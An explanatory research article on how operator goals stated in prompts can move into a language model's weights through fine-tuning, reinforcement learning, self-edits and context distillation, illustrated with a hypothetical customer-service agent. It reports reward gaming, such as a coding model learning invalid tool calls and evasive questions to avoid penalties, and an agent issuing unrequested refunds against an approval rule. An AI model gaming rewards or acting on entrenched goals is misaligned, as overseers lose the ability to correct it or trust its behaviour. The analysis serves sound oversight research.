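# How Goals Stated in Prompts Become Part of a Model's Weights

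## What it means for a goal to move from a prompt into the weights

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to do a job in many steps, such as reading messages, looking things up, taking actions and writing replies. The operator usually states the agent's goal in plain language in a prompt, which the model reads every time it works. Some operators also train the model on records of its own past work. The goal can then also become part of the model's weights, as a tendency that remains even if the goal is deleted from the prompt.

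At a hypothetical online shop, the operator of a customer-service agent instructs it to "resolve as many tickets as possible" (a ticket is one customer's open request) and to ask a human before any refund above 50 euros. Every night the agent writes a reflection on its day, and every week the operator trains the model on those reflections. In month three, the operator decides that speed was the wrong target and replaces the first instruction with one about customer satisfaction. Does the agent still try to resolve as many tickets as possible?

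The shop is imaginary, but companies already run similar systems. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model that the delivery company Meituan uses in seven regions. Meituan has retrained the model five times on the model's own failures, and the share of conversations that an inspection process marked as bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The business rules are in the model's input, where staff can revise them at any time. Meituan's process has two protections that the shop lacks: a separate, stronger model diagnoses each failure, and a person approves each release.

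### Context and weights

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

The context is all the text the model receives when it answers, including the conversation so far, any notes the agent has fetched from its memory, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In commercial products, according to *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), the system prompt specifies such things as the model's persona, safety constraints and output format. The weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any context. In the shop example, the line about resolving tickets is part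 of the context, and so is a reflection when the agent rereads it. Whatever the agent would do without any instructions comes from the weights.

In an ordinary chatbot, nothing passes from the prompt into the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones and rely on diaries and whiteboards. Researchers are trying to change this. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers a Google method that moves what a model learned in use into its weights during an offline phase, and other groups are building self-adapting models that write their own training data. The shop doesn't need these methods because its weekly training session already connects the diary to the weights.

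### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. For each example, the training program checks how probable the model made its tokens, then shifts the weights slightly to make them more probable. The procedure is the same whether the example expresses a fact, a habit or a goal. If the reflections often contain praise for quick closures, training makes that praise more probable, and may well make quick closures themselves more probable.

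Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of text to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to high grades. If the shop graded its agent on tickets closed per hour, that goal could enter the weights through the grade, regardless of the prompt.

Both methods can change all the weights or only an adapter. The most common adapter, called LoRA, leaves the model's large grids of numbers unchanged, learns two thin grids for each, and adds their product to the original. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 (about 16.8 million numbers), two thin grids of width 8 hold 65,536 numbers, roughly 0.4% as many. The operator can store an adapter as a separate file and remove it later, or merge it into the model, after which the weights contain no record of which part came from the adapter.

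KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, Q, lies from another, P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible outcome x, and the result is zero only when P and Q agree. Suppose the shop's agent, when given its instruction, closes a doubtful ticket with probability 0.8 and asks the customer a question with probability 0.2. Without the instruction, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Taking the first pair as P and the second as Q, and using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. (Swapping P and Q gives 0.38, so the order matters.) Now suppose that after some weeks of training, the agent closes doubtful tickets with probability 0.78 even without the instruction. Its divergence from the original, instructed agent is then only about 0.001, so the instruction has become almost redundant for this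 one choice.

Some training programs also minimize KL divergence to make one model match another. Jiang and colleagues give one copy of their model a diagnosis of its mistake and a verified repair, then train the model to match that copy's probabilities without seeing the diagnosis or repair. Other programs use KL divergence as a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the old one.

### Migration and entrenchment

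Migration is a weight update after which a model pursues a goal without the prompt, when it previously pursued that goal only if the prompt stated it. A model that hurried customers along before anyone instructed it to did not acquire that goal from the prompt, so a claim of migration requires measuring the model's behavior without the prompt both before and after training. Surveys of agent memory use a broader term, "parametric internalization", which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides into the internalization of knowledge and of capability. Goals fit awkwardly into both categories because they are neither facts nor skills.

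Entrenchment is how strongly a goal that has moved into the weights resists contrary instructions and later training. A goal can move into the weights without becoming entrenched. For example, an agent may close tickets quickly without being told to, but slow down as soon as someone tells it to take its time.

The context alone can also make a model resist a new instruction, so resistance does not prove entrenchment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that worked towards one goal and then received another in the system prompt, with no change to their weights. Most models failed to keep perfectly to their current goal, and in a test that reversed the goal, GPT and Gemini models adapted much better than standard Qwen and Claude models. An agent with a long record of old work in its context may continue that work, so measuring entrenchment requires clearing the record first.

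The goal usually stays in the prompt when training adds it to the weights, so the process is also closer to copying than to "migration." *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes deliberate versions of this, in which developers train a model to behave as if a fixed prompt were present. In the shop, the prompt is still present, so the agent has the goal in both places and acts much as it would with one copy. The ticket counts in week nine may look like those in week two. Nobody has a reason to suspect that the goal is also in the weights until the operator changes the prompt, weeks after the training.

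### Behaviour, pursuit and self-description

"The goal moved into the weights" can mean that, without the prompt, the model still does what the prompt asked for, that it still pursues the outcome behind the request by whatever route is open, or that it still names the goal as its own when asked. A model can do one of these without the others, and most experiments measure only the first.

To test whether a goal has moved into the weights, researchers typically train a model with helpful text, remove the text, and measure how the model behaves. In *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a model with guidance from a memory of strategies, then tested it on biology questions without the memory. Its accuracy was 68.5%, against 63.6% for a comparison method, and sample answers contained pieces of reasoning structure that were not in the test prompt. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety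 Alignment* (2025) reports a similar test with safety guidelines that a model had written for itself. Much of the safer behaviour remained after the guidelines were removed. In one case, though, the trained model's behaviour contradicted its reasoning. It noted that a request involved explicit consent and concluded that it could answer, but then refused.

Pursuit is harder to test because it requires a situation where the usual action no longer serves the outcome. Suppose the shop installs software that reopens every closed ticket unless the customer confirms the solution. A model that has only the habit keeps pressing "close", while a model that pursues resolved tickets starts asking customers to confirm.

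To study how a model pursues a goal, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for an internal state that forms before the action, persists while the action runs, and allows different means to the same end. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, they found such a state in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they copied that state from a Python task into a C++ one, the model usually went on to write the same operation in C++. They propose that the model keeps rereading its goal from the task description in the prompt instead of carrying it from token to token. These were small goals, such as checking a list for palindromes, and the account may not extend to a goal like clearing a ticket queue. But if it holds more widely, a goal that has moved into the weights must work differently,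 because the prompt no longer contains a description for the model to reread. Good evidence about prompted goals may therefore be of little help in understanding goals in the weights.

Consistent behaviour is not enough to show that a goal has moved into the weights. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tested models in guessing games that required them to keep a secret target in mind. The models changed the target in a significant portion of turns, even when their outward behaviour stayed consistent.

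In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did as well, at 0.28. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the tuned model partly described its behaviour before the training. This is a concern for an agent that is trained every week, because its self-descriptions may be out of date.

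*Technical Report* (2025) reports a contrary result from its goal-drift tests, in which the goals that models stated generally matched what they did. The most likely explanation for the difference is that those models had their goal in the context and could read it there, whereas Blandfort and Pawar were asking about tendencies in the weights. If so, the shop's agent could state its new satisfaction goal quite accurately in month three while an older goal still shaped its work.

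### What changes in month three

Notes alone can change an agent a good deal, even if the operator never trains the model and the reflections just pile up in a file for the agent to consult. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) built a very similar system for simulated bank customers, using a memory product from their own company. After each conversation, the model wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a searchable store, and its weights never changed. When the agent was given the correct solution after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of an agent without the store.

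The shop's agent starts month three with a new instruction followed by some sixty old reflections, many of them about closing tickets fast. It may well keep rushing people. But the notes that cause this are in a file, so the operator can delete them and leave the agent with the new goal and whatever habits the model came with.

The new notes will also need monitoring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) includes a service agent that consults a memory of past satisfaction scores, and the same scenario appears in *ANCHOR* (2026). In one entry, a customer only asked about the return policy, the agent immediately issued a refund, and the interaction scored 99 out of 100. An agent that learns from enough entries like this has an incentive that conflicts with the 50-euro rule.

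Now suppose the weekly training did run for eight or nine rounds, and the operator then changes the instruction and deletes the old notes, so nothing in the context mentions ticket counts any more. If the old goal never migrated, the agent works towards customer satisfaction. If it migrated without becoming entrenched, the agent follows the new instruction where it is clear but closes tickets quickly where it is vague, for example with an ambiguous complaint at the end of a long queue. If the goal is entrenched, the agent closes that complaint even though the prompt tells it to check that the customer is happy, and the operator cannot find the cause in any of the system's files.

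*G-CAST* (2026) reports that, without further training, an e-commerce agent's performance degraded as its application changed over four periods. Jiang and colleagues keep training, but they mix in failures from several versions of the business rules and judge each failure by the rules in force at the time. They aim to teach the model to follow whichever policy it reads rather than follow one policy out of habit.

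The contrast between the two versions of month three rests on claims about reading, editing and deleting, and each needs testing. The claim about reading, that a person can see a goal in a text file but not in a list of numbers, may not hold forever. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports a claim by MIT researchers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from another model's weights alone that it had learned to play the video game Pong, though the models in such demonstrations were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

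The next claim is that people can edit text more precisely than weights. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that people can change text memories however they like. For weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that no firewall separates a model's safety training from its other abilities, so an update aimed at one can damage the other. Text can also be damaged when a model edits it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol rewrote airline and retail service policies for thirty rounds, and the pass rate of an agent working under them fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost items that the model tended not to write on its own raised the rate to 37.8%. A detail such as a 50-euro threshold could be lost this way, but someone could compare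 the two versions and see that it was missing.

Deleting a note removes its contents from the agent's future context, provided that no copy survives elsewhere. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues in favour of text but acknowledges that it is easy to copy. The corresponding claim about weights is that an operator cannot remove a single goal and leave the rest unchanged. A separate adapter is a partial exception because the operator can detach it, but doing so also removes everything else the agent learned in that adapter.

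## Finding the points where a learning agent can train on its own goal

The best time to find the places where training could copy a goal into the weights is before any training happens. Finding them requires a map of the learning loop, the cycle in which the agent's work becomes training data and that data is used to train a new version of the agent. It is easiest to start with the version now in use and trace back to the training job that produced its weights, the file that job read, the program that assembled the file, and what was in the model's context when it wrote the text. In the shop's loop, only the weekly job changes the weights.

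### Five questions for each update

For every update that changes the weights, the operator needs to know:

1. Who wrote the training text: a person, another model or the agent itself?
2. Was the goal in the writer's context at the time?
3. Is the goal still in the input when the training program computes the loss?
4. What decides which examples the program trains on, and how much each one counts?
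5. Does the update stay in the weights, and for how long?

The first two questions belong together because an agent with the ticket instruction in its prompt writes reflections that suit the instruction, whether or not they repeat it. A model that never saw the instruction would favour quick closures only if it already had that habit.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a training text with tokens y₁ to y_T and an input x placed in front of it, the usual loss is

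L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Suppose the training text is a reply that closes a doubtful ticket. If x contains the shop's instruction, training makes that reply more probable after the instruction, and any change in the agent's behavior without the instruction is a side effect. If the program that prepares the data has removed the system prompt, perhaps to save space, training makes the reply more probable without it. For a single choice like this, the loss raises the chosen action's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 with the instruction and 0.4 without it, 1 − p is 0.2 and 0.6, so the same reply raises the score three times as much when the prompt is missing.

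The model can also learn to write the instruction itself. Some training programs compute the loss only on the model's reply, while others compute it on every token, including the prompt. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model choose between these two settings for its own training. An operator can check which setting applies by printing a few training examples exactly as the program receives them and marking the tokens that count towards the loss.

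The way training examples are selected can teach a model a goal that no text mentions. If the shop trains only on reflections from days with high ticket counts, the habits of those days will fill the training set. A rule for discarding examples can have the same effect. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that when the coding company Cursor trained its Composer model on users' reactions, it originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Discarded examples could not earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

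Whether a program keeps the update matters because updates can build on each other. A program that deletes its weight changes after one answer starts the next one from the original weights. If the program instead merges the changes into the model, everything the model writes afterwards comes from the altered weights, including the next batch of training data.

### Five routes into the weights

The table applies the questions to five common kinds of update. The answers describe the usual case, and a particular system may differ.

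| Route | Who writes the training text | Goal in the writer's context? | Goal in the input at the loss? | What selects the examples | Is the update kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of a prompt | A model that has the prompt | Yes, by design | No, by design | The developer's choice of situations | Yes |
| Self-edits | The model that will learn from them | If the request or source material contains it | Usually not when the model trains on the self-edit; yes when it learns to write better ones | The updated model's score on a test | Depends on the system |
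| Fine-tuning on reflections | The agent | Yes | Only if the data file includes the system prompt | Often nothing, or a filter for good results | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on the agent's own trajectories (records of its actions) | The agent, with replies from users and tools | Yes, if the prompt states it | Usually yes | The reward | Yes |
| Test-time training | Usually the user, plus a program that makes variants | If the material at hand contains it | Depends on how the program splits the material | Usually nothing | Usually not |

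Prompt distillation is the only route here meant to make a prompt unnecessary. Cursor uses a form of it in a product, as *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains. The training program inserts a short hint at a point where the model could have done better. For example, if the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might list the available tools. The program then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produces with the hint. These hints correct small errors, but the same procedure would allow a hint that states a goal.

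Fine-tuning on reflections can do much the same thing by accident. The agent writes its reflections with the goal in its context, and if the data file leaves out the system prompt, the model learns to produce the same text without the goal in its context. This row may matter most to the shop's operator, because the result depends on a formatting decision that somebody may have made to save money.

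In reinforcement learning the prompt usually stays in the input, since the program trains the model on the situations in which it acted. The reward is then the more direct way in. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simple example from Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It assigns a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

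0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximizes this reward will follow the 25% rule even though no prompt mentions it. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.) Strictly speaking this is not migration, because the model never received the rule as text. But it leaves a disposition in the weights all the same, and an operator who reviewed only the prompts would miss it.

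### SEAL, step by step

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), a system by Zweiger and colleagues, has two nested loops. The inner loop updates a model on text that the model has written, and the outer loop trains the model to write text that produces better updates.

In the main experiment, the inner loop teaches the model the contents of one passage from SQuAD, a standard collection of short texts with questions. The model reads the passage along with a request to list its implications. The program splits the list at the line breaks and fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the lines, using each as a separate training document. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

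The outer loop uses those marks as a reward. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five different lists, and the program runs the inner loop on each list three times with different random seeds. These 750 small training runs take about six hours on two H100 processors. The program keeps the list that led to the best score for each passage, then fine-tunes the model on the 50 resulting pairs of request and list. Zweiger and colleagues ran the outer loop twice.

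The method of sampling many attempts and training on the successful ones is called ReST-EM. With N passages, M self-edits for each, and a reward r that is 1 for a successful self-edit and 0 for any other, the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) is approximately

∇L ≈ − (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the context with the passage and SEᵢⱼ is the j-th self-edit written for it. A failed self-edit has r = 0 and drops out of the sum, so this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. The researchers also tried two more elaborate methods, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

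Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B. Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists of implications raised it to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from lists written by GPT-4.1. So a little under half of the 13.5-point gain over training on the passage alone came from having the model restate the text, and the rest came from selecting the better restatements. When the model learned 200 passages in one training run, SEAL's accuracy was 43.8%.

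A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Here the self-edit specified which variations of the example grids to create, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which tokens to count in the loss. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced settings that led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%) after the outer loop, against 8 of 40 (20%) before it. The attempts covered eight puzzles that the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to configure its own training, but little evidence of how often this would work on puzzles in general.

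Zweiger and colleagues also updated one model on a series of passages, without any method for protecting old knowledge, and retested it on the earlier passages after each update. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined, although the model did not collapse. Later updates might similarly weaken a goal that had entered the weights, or weaken a tendency that had been restraining that goal.

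SEAL moved facts and task skills into the model's weights, but the experiments did not test whether it could do the same with a goal. The main reason to think it might is that fine-tuning uses the same procedure for every kind of text. However, training on a passage in its original wording taught the model almost nothing it could use to answer questions, so a goal that appears only once or twice in the training data may also have little effect. Sixty reflections that express the same goal in different words look more like SEAL's lists of implications.

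### Where a goal could enter a self-edit

Suppose the shop replaced its weekly reflections with self-edits. With its normal system prompt in place, the agent would read a customer conversation and list some implications, one of which might be that it could have closed the ticket two messages earlier. In SEAL's inner loop, the training documents contain the list but not the request that produced it. If the shop did the same, the agent would train on the remark about closing earlier without the instruction that prompted it.

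In the outer loop, by contrast, the request stays in the input, as the term p(SE | C) in the formula shows. Training there changes how the model responds to requests for self-edits. A goal that entered here might hardly affect the agent's conversations with customers at first, but it could affect what the agent writes in its next batch of training data. A reviewer who tested only customer conversations could miss this effect.

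A goal can also enter the weights through the reward. If the shop scored each self-edit by how many tickets the updated agent closed per hour, the program would keep whichever self-edits made the agent faster, even if they never mentioned speed. It could keep a list of tips on writing brief, final-sounding replies, and every line might look harmless to a reviewer.

SEAL limits this problem somewhat because its test questions come from the dataset. This also makes the method harder to use widely, since most text has no questions attached. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the text is still in context. If an agent had a goal in its prompt, that goal could then influence both the training text and the test used to judge it.

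Repeated selection may also magnify a slight preference. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let a model search over a wider range of training templates and found that ReST-EM-style updates quickly concentrated on a small set of winners, which made the self-edits alike. If the early winners described success in terms of ticket counts, later ones might well do the same. The experiment did not involve goals, so this too is an extrapolation.

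Zweiger and colleagues' design suggests two ways to reduce the risk that a model trains on its own goal. A self-edit containing only settings, as in the ARC experiment, has little room for a statement of purpose, though the reward can still favour some settings over others. They also note that one model could write the self-edits and another could learn from them. If the writing model never saw the shop's system prompt, the goal would have one fewer way to enter the training text.

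### Weight changes without any training text

By November 2026, two groups had gone further and let a model write its own weight changes directly, without any training text. The operator of such a system has to ask who wrote the weight change.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a method in which a 27-billion-parameter model answers 500 maths problems, examines its own activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works), and writes a program that constructs a small change to its weights. One approach suggested in the model's prompt is to find the average difference between a layer's activations on wrong answers and on right ones, then weaken the layer's output in that direction. Eight sessions each produce a candidate change. A separate program tests all eight on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one into the model if it improves accuracy. The altered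 model then writes the next change.

Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The same problems were also used to pick the best of eight candidates, which favours lucky ones. On a test set not used for selection, the gain was smaller, from 76.30% to 77.75%. The fifth generation brought no improvement.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave another 27-billion-parameter model a similar task and let it decide whether to submit its change. In five of the first eight sessions where a change was checked on reserved problems, the model withdrew it. The most successful change raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. The unedited model often failed by running on until it reached the token limit, in one case after repeating a sentence 549 times. The edited model ran out of tokens less often.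 The edit changed a habit, which is closer to a disposition than the facts in SEAL are. Smaller models from the same family either made no change or damaged themselves.

In both systems, the model's instructions described what the change should achieve, so the aim was in its context. Zhang and Li's system selected changes by maths accuracy and limited their size, so a change that improved maths could pass even if it also affected how the model responds to instructions. However, the system stores each accepted change as a program and a separate set of numbers, which a reviewer can inspect and reverse.

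### Test-time training

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the input it has been given, before or while it answers. Researchers used it in image recognition before they applied it to language models. In late 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC puzzles. Their program took the few solved examples that came with a puzzle, created rotated, mirrored and resized copies, and fine-tuned the model on them before it attempted the unsolved grid. Zweiger and colleagues report that combining these updates with examples in the context worked better than the examples alone. SEAL's ARC experiment used the same procedure but let the model choose the settings.

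Some later methods need no answer key. Zweiger and colleagues describe several, including a 2025 method called test-time reinforcement learning, that reward a model for its confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Other methods skip training at the moment of use. Generative Adapter and Text-to-LoRA, which Zhang and Li discuss as related work, train a separate network beforehand to turn a piece of context directly into an adapter. If the context included the shop's system prompt, the adapter could contain the goal a moment later.

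An update matters for migration only if the program keeps it. If the program discards the update after answering, the next customer gets the original weights, which retain nothing of a goal in the first customer's context. Zhang and Li note that SEAL discards its adapted weights after each episode, whereas another system, MASS, merges an adapter trained on the model's self-evaluated work. The two training steps might look identical in a log, so finding out which model is accumulating changes requires checking whether the update was later kept or discarded.

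Text that an agent writes while its weights are temporarily altered remains after those weights are discarded. If the agent wrote a reflection during that time and the weekly job trained on it, the effect of the temporary update could outlast the update. SEAL has a link of this kind, because the scores of its discarded models determine what the outer loop keeps. An update that lasts "until the task is finished" is also temporary for a puzzle, but could last for months in an agent with a standing assignment.

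Some designs have no clear line between temporary and permanent changes. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope, an experimental Google model whose parts change at different rates. Fast parts handle the immediate context and slower ones capture more stable patterns, while the deep layers stay mostly fixed. The operator of such a model would have to find out how long each part keeps its changes and whether the slower parts learn from the faster ones.

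### Which products learn from use

Cursor's two models are well-documented examples of products whose weights change with use. One of them, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to Jain, in September 2025 Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Speed matters because this form of reinforcement learning needs actions from the current version of the model, and those actions are out of date as soon as the weights change. Cursor credited the method with a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

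By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues say the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result for regressions before release. In a comparative test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

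At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The tests before release did not catch this, but Cursor noticed during monitoring that the rate of edits had fallen, and changed the reward. A user, or a reviewer reading a single conversation, could easily have mistaken the behaviour for caution.

SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The article covers the app's interface and choice of models, not training, so the five-hour cycle is best treated as Cursor's practice in March 2026. The cycle applied to Composer, not to the other companies' models available in the app.

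Businesses can also buy this kind of loop. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns records of a model's work into training data, and its main example is a customer-support agent. Staff edits to the agent's draft replies become preference data, and reopened tickets count as bad outcomes. The customer decides how often to retrain. The announcement is a vendor's description of its own product, with no measurements, but it shows how little a business would need to build itself. Meituan's customer-service model belongs in the same group.

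General-purpose assistants seem to work differently. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights in large steps before release, not during chats. Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Neither account comes from a frontier laboratory, and both date from January 2026 or earlier. Where a company does use customer conversations to train its next model, the same five questions apply, but the updates are months apart instead of hours. Fixed weights also have a commercial advantage, according to Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, because customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

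Many products store what they learn as text instead of updating the model's weights. Coding agents keep instructions and lessons in files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. Cursor extended this approach with Projects, a workspace released in beta in autumn 2026. According to the French report *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*, a coordinating agent keeps a project's context over months and passes tasks to other agents that share that context. A goal in such a workspace can persist for a long time and reach many agents without any change to the weights.

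The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies waste their most valuable data by not training on what happens when their models are used. It also presents the opposing view that models may not need to learn in their weights if six months of experience can fit into the context. An operator who takes the second approach can leave the goal in a file, but the goal could still enter the weights if someone later uses those six months of notes as training data.

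## Training a prompt into the weights on purpose

A long system prompt takes computing time on every request, so developers sometimes train its effect into the weights and then delete it. Experiments with this method show most clearly that a prompt's effect can move into the weights, because the researchers know which text they removed and can compare the model's behaviour with the prompt before training to its behaviour without the prompt after training.

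### Context distillation

The standard method, context distillation, uses two copies of a model. The teacher receives the prompt c and a question x, while the student receives only x. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, about an assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a 2022 paper by Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong.

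In the ordinary version, the teacher writes a reply y, and the training program minimizes a divergence that Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write as

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

The teacher's weights θ stay fixed, while the student's weights θc start as a copy of θ and change during training. A student trained on a single question could memorize the reply, so developers usually have a model generate many questions and average the loss over them. The student's input doesn't include the prompt, so the student learns only from the prompt's effect on the teacher's replies.

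At the shop, the operator would collect a few thousand customer messages, have the instructed agent answer them, and train a copy that doesn't see the instruction to give the same answers. The method works for any text that changes a model's behaviour. Charakorn and colleagues consider safety and alignment prompts especially good candidates, because these otherwise have to stay in the context for as long as the product runs.

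### On-policy distillation

Ordinary context distillation has a weakness called exposure bias. The student trains on replies the teacher wrote, but when deployed it has to continue text it wrote itself. If it opens with a sentence the teacher would never write, it hasn't been trained to continue from there.

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, therefore train the student on its own replies, which is what "on-policy" means. Each step of their method, OPCD, works as follows:

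1. The student answers a question without the prompt.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and the program records the probabilities the teacher assigns at each position in that answer.
3. The program computes the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at every position, and averages the results.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average. The changed student then answers new questions.

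The loss is

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

Here E is the average over questions and answers, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. To reduce computation, the program includes only the student's 256 most probable tokens. Training took 50 steps of 128 examples each, or 6,400 answers.

The calculation for one token can be done by hand. Suppose the shop's agent is replying to a doubtful ticket, and its next token could be "Resolved", "Could" (the start of a question) or "Sorry". The teacher is instructed to resolve as many tickets as possible, and the student has no instruction.

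| Next word | Student (p) | Teacher (q) | p · ln(p/q) | Change in the student's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Resolved" | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.294 | +0.470 |
| "Could" | 0.50 | 0.15 | +0.602 | −0.309 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.277 | −0.160 |

The fourth column adds up to a divergence of about 0.585 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last column, p · (0.585 − ln(p/q)), is the direction of change in the raw scores that reduces the divergence fastest. The update makes "Resolved" more probable and the other two words less probable. If the program applied exactly these changes, the student's probabilities would become 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, and the divergence would fall to about 0.27. A real update is much smaller and changes weights that the model uses for every reply, so it also affects replies to tickets that were not in the training data.

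This is called the reverse KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first in the formula. Ordinary context distillation uses the forward divergence, which puts the teacher's probabilities first. The choice makes little difference for this token. The forward divergence is 0.535, and its changes to the raw scores are +0.50, −0.35 and −0.15.

Forward and reverse KL divergence differ when a word is likely under one model and almost impossible under the other. Suppose the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.001. That word contributes 0.3 · ln(300), or 1.71, to the forward divergence but only −0.006 to the reverse divergence. Forward KL therefore trains the student to cover everything the teacher might generate, while reverse KL mostly trains it not to generate what the teacher wouldn't. Ye and colleagues argue that forward KL can lead to overly broad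 distributions and hallucinations when the student can't fully reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

A model learns rare behaviour more slowly with the reverse divergence. In the same example, the forward method raises the neglected word's raw score by about 0.3, and the reverse method by around 0.01 or less. On-policy distillation should therefore work well for a goal that makes an existing behaviour more frequent, such as closing tickets, but slowly for one that requires something the model almost never does unprompted. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

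### Results with two system prompts

Ye and colleagues tested OPCD on two system prompts that other researchers had optimized. The medical prompt describes an assistant that analyses the options carefully, chooses the best one and explains its reasoning. The safety prompt is an instruction to give a balanced assessment of a statement, with attention to sarcasm and hateful language. Neither prompt contains facts that would answer a test question. The medical test had 500 multiple-choice questions. In the safety test, the model had to decide whether each of 500 short texts was offensive or hateful.

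| Test and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation, no prompt | OPCD, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
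| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

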